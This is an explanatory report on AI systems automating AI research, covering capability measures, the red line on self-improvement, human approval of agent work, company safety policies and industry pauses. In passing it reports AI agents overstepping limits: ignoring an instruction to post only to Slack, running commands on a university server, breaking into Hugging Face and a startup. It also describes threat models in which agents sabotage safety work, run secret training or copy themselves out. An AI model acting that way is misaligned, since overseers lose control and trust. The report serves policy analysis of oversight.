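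How serious these limits are depends partly on how wasteful research is now. A good researcher may learn from one experiment what a poor one learns from ten, so better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of computers. It has therefore become important to measure AI's research judgement.

### How much AI research can AI do?

AI is strongest at programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon's long-run doubling time at about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was about 3.6 months by November. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

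The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid part of the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could be as low as about 12 or as high as about 62.

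Models are weaker when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a narrower kind of judgement, the ability to decide which experiment to run and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model they were testing described each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent always carried it out, which kept programming skill out of the score. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as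 the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, reaching the same result in less than half the computing time, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

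The models mostly adapted and combined known methods. In 540 of their submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found no entirely new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the problems and the short time limit may explain this as much as the models do. A clearer weakness was that the models were worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

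Choosing experiments better has a similar effect to adding chips, which partly answers the objection about computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that, if AI ran an entire laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham's group considered reasonable. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, because real AI development uses far more than one chip and rarely has such a clean score.

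Open-ended research remains much harder for agents. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of trying another approach. There were only two cases, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the faults are specific enough to be convincing.

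### What the companies report

AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. OpenAI's code output per contributor is several times what it was before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, but the company warned that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. For example, an agent can write a thousand lines for an experiment that wasn't worth running.

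OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, one specialist in the first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. Researchers also thought they were still better than AI at choosing what to investigate, though another researcher doubted this would last long.

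These figures are far below METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. The gap in ability is real, since OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The slower growth is harder to interpret. Employees may hand over harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could rise slowly even if the agents were getting better quickly.

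METR tried to estimate the overall effect at one company. From August to October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Employees had estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. People were still in control of the research and mainly used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

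OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That difference is far less than a doubling, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, because the periods overlap and the measurements differ.

### Why no measure covers the whole loop

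In a complete loop, AI would choose a question, design and run the experiments, judge the results and use them to train a better model, which would then do each step better. METR's time horizons mostly cover programming. TasteVal covers the design and interpretation of experiments after a person has chosen the problem. Code counts measure only output, and OpenAI's success rates apply only to the tasks its employees chose to give to AI. The self-improvement experiments feed results back into the system, but the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a fixed model, and SEAL was learning to solve small puzzles.

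METR's study of Anthropic comes closest because it looks at how fast the finished models improve. But its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and a system could become very good at these without becoming equally good at choosing research directions. People also stayed involved, so the study can't show what would happen without them.

AI could also double the speed of research only once. If the next model adds nothing further, progress stays at the new speed. To tell whether the loop is accelerating by itself, someone would have to follow several generations of models and separate the effect of AI from changes in staff and computing power. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this, and its view changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't easily check the finding, because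 the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up too.

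## Who should approve AI systems that build AI systems?

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, drawn up in Beijing in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company can't avoid it by having its model design a successor.

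The rule covers what an AI is able to do, so a model that could train its successor would break it even if it had never tried, unless something reliably stopped it. The rule requires a person to take part in the work as well as approve it. The scientists wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would stay within the limit, through thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

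### What counts as approval?

The scientists did not define approval, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that nobody had settled what would make it meaningful. The question has since become practical. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a company asks a team of agents to build its next model, a person could approve the work in at least three ways.

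If a person must approve each change, the agents propose 2,000 changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the company needs 500 hours of review a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would probably get careless, as Anthropic's testers did after dozens of permission requests. Reviewing changes one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several changes together. One edit might loosen a filter on the training data, and another, three weeks later, might add a source that the old filter would have rejected.

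A person could approve the agents' research plan. For example, they could allow the agents to test three ways of choosing training data on small models, using at most 1% of the company's computing power, and require them to come back before training anything larger. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often. But agents may depart from the plan, just as OpenAI's long-running model ignored the instruction to post only to Slack.

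Approving only the finished model takes the least human time and provides the least control. The decision depends on tests that the agents may have written and the new model may recognise. Approval also comes too late to satisfy the red line, because the agents have already built a system of similar or greater ability with hardly any human assistance.

Approving plans is the most workable of these options, provided that the company enforces the limits in software and people still read the few changes that affect safety. The company should also review the finished model. But these checks work only if the person approving the work understands it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of its research.

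### Four precautions and two deadlines

Clymer and colleagues tried to set out what developers should have in place before agents do most of the research. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop that the Safe AI Forum organised, with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government in several countries. Its authors include researchers from Redwood Research, Shanghai AI Lab, and Fudan and Tsinghua universities. The group agreed on four recommendations, each with a deadline.

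| Deadline | What developers should do | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering. | Thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and why it thinks they are safe. | Agents sabotage safety work, for example by falsifying an experiment or planting dangerous goals in training data. |
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering. | Be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. | Agents start a secret training run, or use computers meant for experiments to study how to defeat the company's safeguards. |
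| Agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic abilities. | Quickly tell the home government about new catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally. | Governments learn too late to prepare or intervene. |
| Agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic abilities. | Secure critical software against spies, insiders and the AI itself. | Thieves steal it, or an AI copies itself out, and the stolen or escaped system keeps improving. |

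A thought experiment defines the earlier deadline. A company with 1,000 researchers and engineers reaches it when losing its agents would hurt productivity more than laying off 500 of those people. No company will test this, so it has to be estimated. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, how long a task they can complete and how helpful staff find them. Each of these measures can mislead. Anthropic's 80% is a share of code rather than a measure of productivity, and METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity.

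The later deadline is the point at which agents could, within about a year, improve AI until it was able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues called that amount "little compute", which is a generous use of the term. They thought this point might never come, and they proposed no measurement for it because slow improvement now may not reveal whether a jump will come later.

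They described both deadlines as ways to focus discussion, and neither is binding. Their advice on understanding is still the most useful answer to the question the red line left open. They argued that developers should understand the safety-critical details themselves and should not let AI systems assess the evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. By that standard, a manager's approval of a model does not really count if it relies on the agents' own summary.

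Clymer and colleagues also warned that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Less than two years later, Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for automated research.

### What the companies' own policies require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all named automated AI research as a danger in their safety policies, but they disagree about how much automation should trigger action. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity.

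| Policy | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A research agent is better than any human scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
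| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI plausibly causes much of a doubling in the pace of progress. | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and outside review of its risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model substantially speeds up AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI at a similar cost. | Tighter security for the weights |

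Doubling the pace of AI progress squares a year's growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years would fit into one, and the scale would grow by a factor of 81. At five times the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9^5, or about 59,000. OpenAI measures progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but its harshest response clearly depends on a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold, which takes effect far earlier and requires less.

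Google DeepMind's 2025 policy also defined the risk more narrowly. As Clymer and colleagues note, it described the risk as misuse of models that speed up AI progress. This covers a thief who uses a stolen model to build a stronger one, but not obviously a company that loses track of what its own agents are building.

Anthropic was the first of the three to seriously test its rule. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 it told investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about the company's direction.

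It makes sense to act on a forecast because, by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged that it noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, almost exactly the threshold. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models and did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

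The consequences have also weakened over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It replaced that promise in February 2026 and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include making a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor a company's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting those recommendations by itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result a plan of action instead of a set of commitments.

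Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Still, its policy promises to delay development as needed if it has a model beyond the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. But leading American companies are usually only months apart, so this condition may never be met. A threshold without a pause can still improve security and monitoring, but it can't give people more time.

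### Brakes, waiting periods and bans

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities could advance faster than people can understand and control them.

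The letter's signatories wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares the request to installing brakes, and adds that the signatories disagreed among themselves. The vagueness of the request probably helped to attract senior people. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" does not commit it to anything today.

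In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies to coordinate now rather than wait for a new law, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

On 30 November, Amodei made the most specific proposal. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so that people can study a model before it helps build the next one. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Turchin had compared limits on self-improvement to a reactor's controls.

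The comparison is apt because the delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose each model helps to build its successor, and nothing starts until the wait is over:

| Time to build a model | Time per generation with a 14-day wait | Time per generation with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 100 days |

With a 90-day wait, a company could produce at most about four generations of models a year, however fast its agents worked. Older models would continue the research during the wait, which would reduce the slowdown. The rule also wouldn't limit how much each generation improves.

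On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks. He still opposed a full pause because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued during the delay.

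A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. The levels could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. They left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

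Some politicians want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is closer to the 2024 red line and would let companies improve AI by other means.

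Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has instead called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI, warning on 30 November that it might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. He has not yet said what control would require of an engineer whose agents propose 2,000 changes a day, and the red line doesn't specify this either.

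### Objections to collective limits

Any limit on self-improvement needs to define it. An agent that adds "run the tests twice" to its own notes has improved itself, but nobody wants a government to license that. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its test scores through a series of fairly small changes, so exempting small changes would not solve the problem. A definition based on dangerous traits could cover too much. The magazine Reason objected in November that the Sanders–Casar act would criminalise AI that people already use.

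OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a number, but Pachocki acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Verification would be difficult even with a perfect definition. An inspector might notice a huge training run from the number of chips it uses, but it would be much harder to tell from outside whether a chip is running a research agent or answering customers' questions. Amodei's proposals therefore include independent assessors with the same access as employees. That could work in companies that have to admit them, but a country that did not trust another's inspectors would need other evidence. The letter's signatories conceded that the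 tools for this do not exist yet.

Companies also have a strong incentive to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that continues can gain a lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't, although all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

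Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to wait, and each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days, the waits for two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. This is a worst case, because older models would keep working during the waits. Still, the possible loss of that lead explains why Amodei wants a legal limit for everyone in the United States, and why such a limit would be hard to sustain for long without China's participation.

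A limit could also slow research that makes AI safer. People may need AI's help to check systems that produce more code than people can read, and a company that falls behind has weaker models to study. Anthropic's exemption for safety work addresses part of this objection but creates a loophole. An agent that gets better at finding faulty training tasks makes the next model more trustworthy and probably more capable, so somebody would have to decide whether that work counts as safety work.

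Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, doubted that a regulator should decide. He complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials who could stop it. Le Pogam also thought that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competition. This point is especially relevant to Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before its chief executive asked for regulation.

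But the people who now make these decisions have a more direct interest in approving them. Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior employee give final approval to its risk reports and to the plans that depend on them. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety.

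## Why did developers set the early rules aside?

Developers had broken most of the rules on Tegmark's "Don't-do-list" by the time he published it in April 2023. They did so through ordinary product releases, each with its own precaution or safety argument.

| Date | Release | What it made ordinary | Safety reason or precaution at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API. | Outsiders building on a company's model | OpenAI can respond to misuse and widen access gradually. |
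| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot. | Models that write code | Programmers should test and review its suggestions. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI adds plugins to ChatGPT. | Browsing, running code and using other companies' services | The browser can't submit forms, code runs in a sandbox, and only a few users get access at first. |
| February 2024 | OpenAI tests memory in ChatGPT. | Remembering a user between conversations | Users can view and delete memories or switch the feature off. |
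| October 2024 | Anthropic lets Claude operate a computer. | Control of a mouse and keyboard | It is better to start before models become more dangerous. |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator. | Agents that complete jobs on websites | The agent asks the user before important steps, such as a purchase. |

Some of the early precautions didn't last. WebGPT couldn't submit forms in 2021, and neither could ChatGPT's browser in 2023. Less than two years later, Operator was designed to fill in forms, and developers had replaced the technical limit with a question to the user. No single release looked like the abandonment of a rule, which probably made each one easier to defend.

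### Is an isolated AI useless?

One explanation is that nobody would build a powerful AI and then lock it away. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI whose computers were buried in concrete would be "safe, but useless", because an AI that can't affect the world can't cure cancer.

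Yudkowsky and Soares argue that limited contact doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who builds the machines it designs. If the designs are beyond human understanding, Alice can't check what they will do, so the AI is acting on the world through her without having to trick her into letting it out. On this argument, people lose the safety of the box as soon as they use its output. Yudkowsky and Soares also expected companies to widen access because an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money.

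The argument is strong for an AI far more capable than people, but "useless" is too strong a word for the models that companies were selling. ChatGPT became hugely popular in the winter of 2022–23, before it could open a web page. A model can translate a letter or find a mistake in a program without a live connection, and a person can check the result. Browsing made an already useful and popular product better and more profitable. Usefulness therefore explains why companies gave the public access to models much better than it explains why they connected the models to the internet.

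Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody, including the companies, should build such an AI, because neither a box nor any existing training method would make it safe.

### Did developers ever accept the rules?

There was hardly any rule about programming for developers to break, although Tegmark assumes in his complaint that they knew the rules and broke them. Keeping AI off the internet was a more familiar idea, but WebGPT's developers thought their model was too weak to pose much danger online.

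Many researchers also thought the rules were meant for a distant future. Tegmark acknowledged that, until shortly before 2023, about half of AI researchers expected human-level AI to be at least decades away. A researcher with this view could agree that a superintelligence should stay offline and still see no reason to restrict GPT-3.

This is the best explanation for code, but it doesn't explain the people in charge as well. Tegmark quotes Sam Altman describing the worst outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us", and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, arguing against moving fast and breaking things. They took the danger seriously and released products anyway, so they must have had other reasons.

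### Does gradual release make AI safer?

OpenAI's main safety argument was for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable models and learning from each. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), the company argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. That December, OpenAI (2023) wrote that its experience with iterative deployment had helped it improve its safety systems. Anthropic used similar reasoning for computer use in 2024, saying it wanted to deal with the safety problems before the stakes were too high.

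Releases did reveal faults that private testing would have found more slowly or might have missed. Outsiders found prompt injection attacks on one product after another, and companies fixed most of the vulnerabilities while agents could still do fairly little. The Replit deletion led the company to separate its customers' test and live databases.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A defender could answer that early chatbots, unlike early carbon emissions, did no harm. Critics replied that chatbots "burn timeline", or use up the time left to prepare.

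For example, suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and safety researchers need 15 years to finish their work. A popular chatbot then attracts so much money and talent to the field that dangerous AI is only 12 years away. The chatbot has harmed nobody, but unless it also speeds up the safety work by at least three years, that work won't be finished in time. Nobody can measure either effect well, so it's hard to say whether iterative deployment has made AI safer overall.

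The strategy also depends on people acting on what they learn. AISI kept giving models internet access in its tests because earlier, weaker models had caused no trouble. A run of harmless releases can make people more confident without making the next model safer. Some faults also appear before release, when the public can't help find them. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and one of them was unreleased.

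### Public access and published weights

Tegmark's third rule was not to offer a public API. A public API lets a customer's program send thousands of requests without a person typing any of them. The customer can also add tools, memory and a loop that the developer never planned, as AutoGPT's creator did with GPT-4.

But the developer still runs the model, so can filter requests and look for patterns of misuse. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control.

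| | Selected users | Public API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | People and organisations the developer chooses | Almost anyone who accepts the terms | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | Yes, though misuse may look ordinary | No |
| Can the developer take the model back? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who loses most? | People the developer leaves out | Customers who need privacy or a guarantee of access | Potential victims if the model turns out to be dangerous |

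OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats these as different risks. Deciding to publish a model's weights can require a new safety assessment even if the model hasn't changed, and the tests should account for the possibility that people will train it further. The framework also counts "trust-based access" as a safeguard if OpenAI can show that the people who receive a model won't use it to cause severe harm.

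OpenAI tried staged access in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published larger and larger versions over nine months while looking for misuse, found no strong evidence of any, and then published the full weights. This was an easy precaution to take, though it's hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything.

Anthropic had a stronger reason in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Restricting access gives the maintainers of widely used programs time to fix the flaws a model finds before criminals get a similar model.

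The head start goes only to those the company chooses. A bank may be able to search its own software for flaws while the small boat company that takes bookings online has to wait for others to find and fix its flaws. Outside researchers also can't easily check what the company says about a model they can't use. And restricting customers doesn't change how a model behaves inside the company, as when Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server.

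An open letter in July 2026 took the opposite side and defended open weights. The case for them is partly that a small number of companies shouldn't decide who may use an important technology. Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can study published weights directly, and much of the work on filtering dangerous knowledge out of models depends on this. Publishing weights gives every defender, not just the largest, access to the same model.

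But they also give it to every attacker at once, and permanently. That is a reason to stage access to the few models that can break into well-defended systems or help someone make a biological weapon, but a weak reason not to publish other models. Tegmark's rule against any public API would have gone much further than either side of the current debate wants.

### What company policies say about rivals

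Tegmark blamed competition for the broken rules. "No player can pause alone," he wrote. OpenAI's leaders made a related argument in May 2023, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports. They wrote that building AI was getting cheaper every year, that more and more groups were doing it, and that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

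When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it wanted revenue to pay for its research. Hardly anyone else was selling a comparable model, so competition doesn't explain this first step very well. Competition explains more of what came later, and companies have since written it into their safety policies.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers the case where another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

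- doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change; and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, allowing OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but not remove them. Tegmark still said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions.

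Their worry is reasonable. Suppose a rival releases a model that can break into banks and puts no filter on it. OpenAI could replace a strict filter with a mediocre one and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since criminals could already use the rival's model. A more reckless rival makes the conditions easier to meet, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

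Anthropic changed its policy more, dropping its promise to pause in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could reach the highest level of security by itself.

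Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that the company had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic replied in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had presented the policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Earlier versions of the policy partly support both views. The 2023 version allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but this exception appeared in a footnote that was easy to miss.

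The July 2026 version makes three commitments that depend on what rivals do. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which are those beyond Anthropic's threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead. | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards. | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does. |
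| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay. |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, it has to explain that reasoning and describe what it has done to seek regulation. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. GovAI noted that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections, so the change mostly affects future models. But a promise to pause would have mattered most for those models.

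Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and that some now disregarded companies' safety promises entirely. This loss of trust is serious because a company that slows down voluntarily needs its rivals to believe that it won't quietly speed up again.

### Can one company stop alone?

Several companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic delayed its next major model in November, nine months after saying it couldn't commit to acting alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

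These decisions had drawbacks. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff couldn't continue with their work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had set OpenAI back against its competitors. Not all of its rivals slowed down too. The payments news site PYMNTS headlined its report on the August slowdown *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

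WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company, but under a simple account of competitive pressure, the shares should have fallen.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Some outside evidence supports the general idea, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic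 therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

Tegmark was wrong if he meant no company can pause alone for a few weeks. OpenAI's pauses are a poor test of whether a company can pause alone for longer, because OpenAI had urgent security problems to fix and its models had already attacked other companies. Anthropic's delay is a better test, since Amodei said no particular incident had caused it, though the company kept selling its existing models and doing smaller research.

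A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. By then a rival may have caught up, and waiting longer would hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did.

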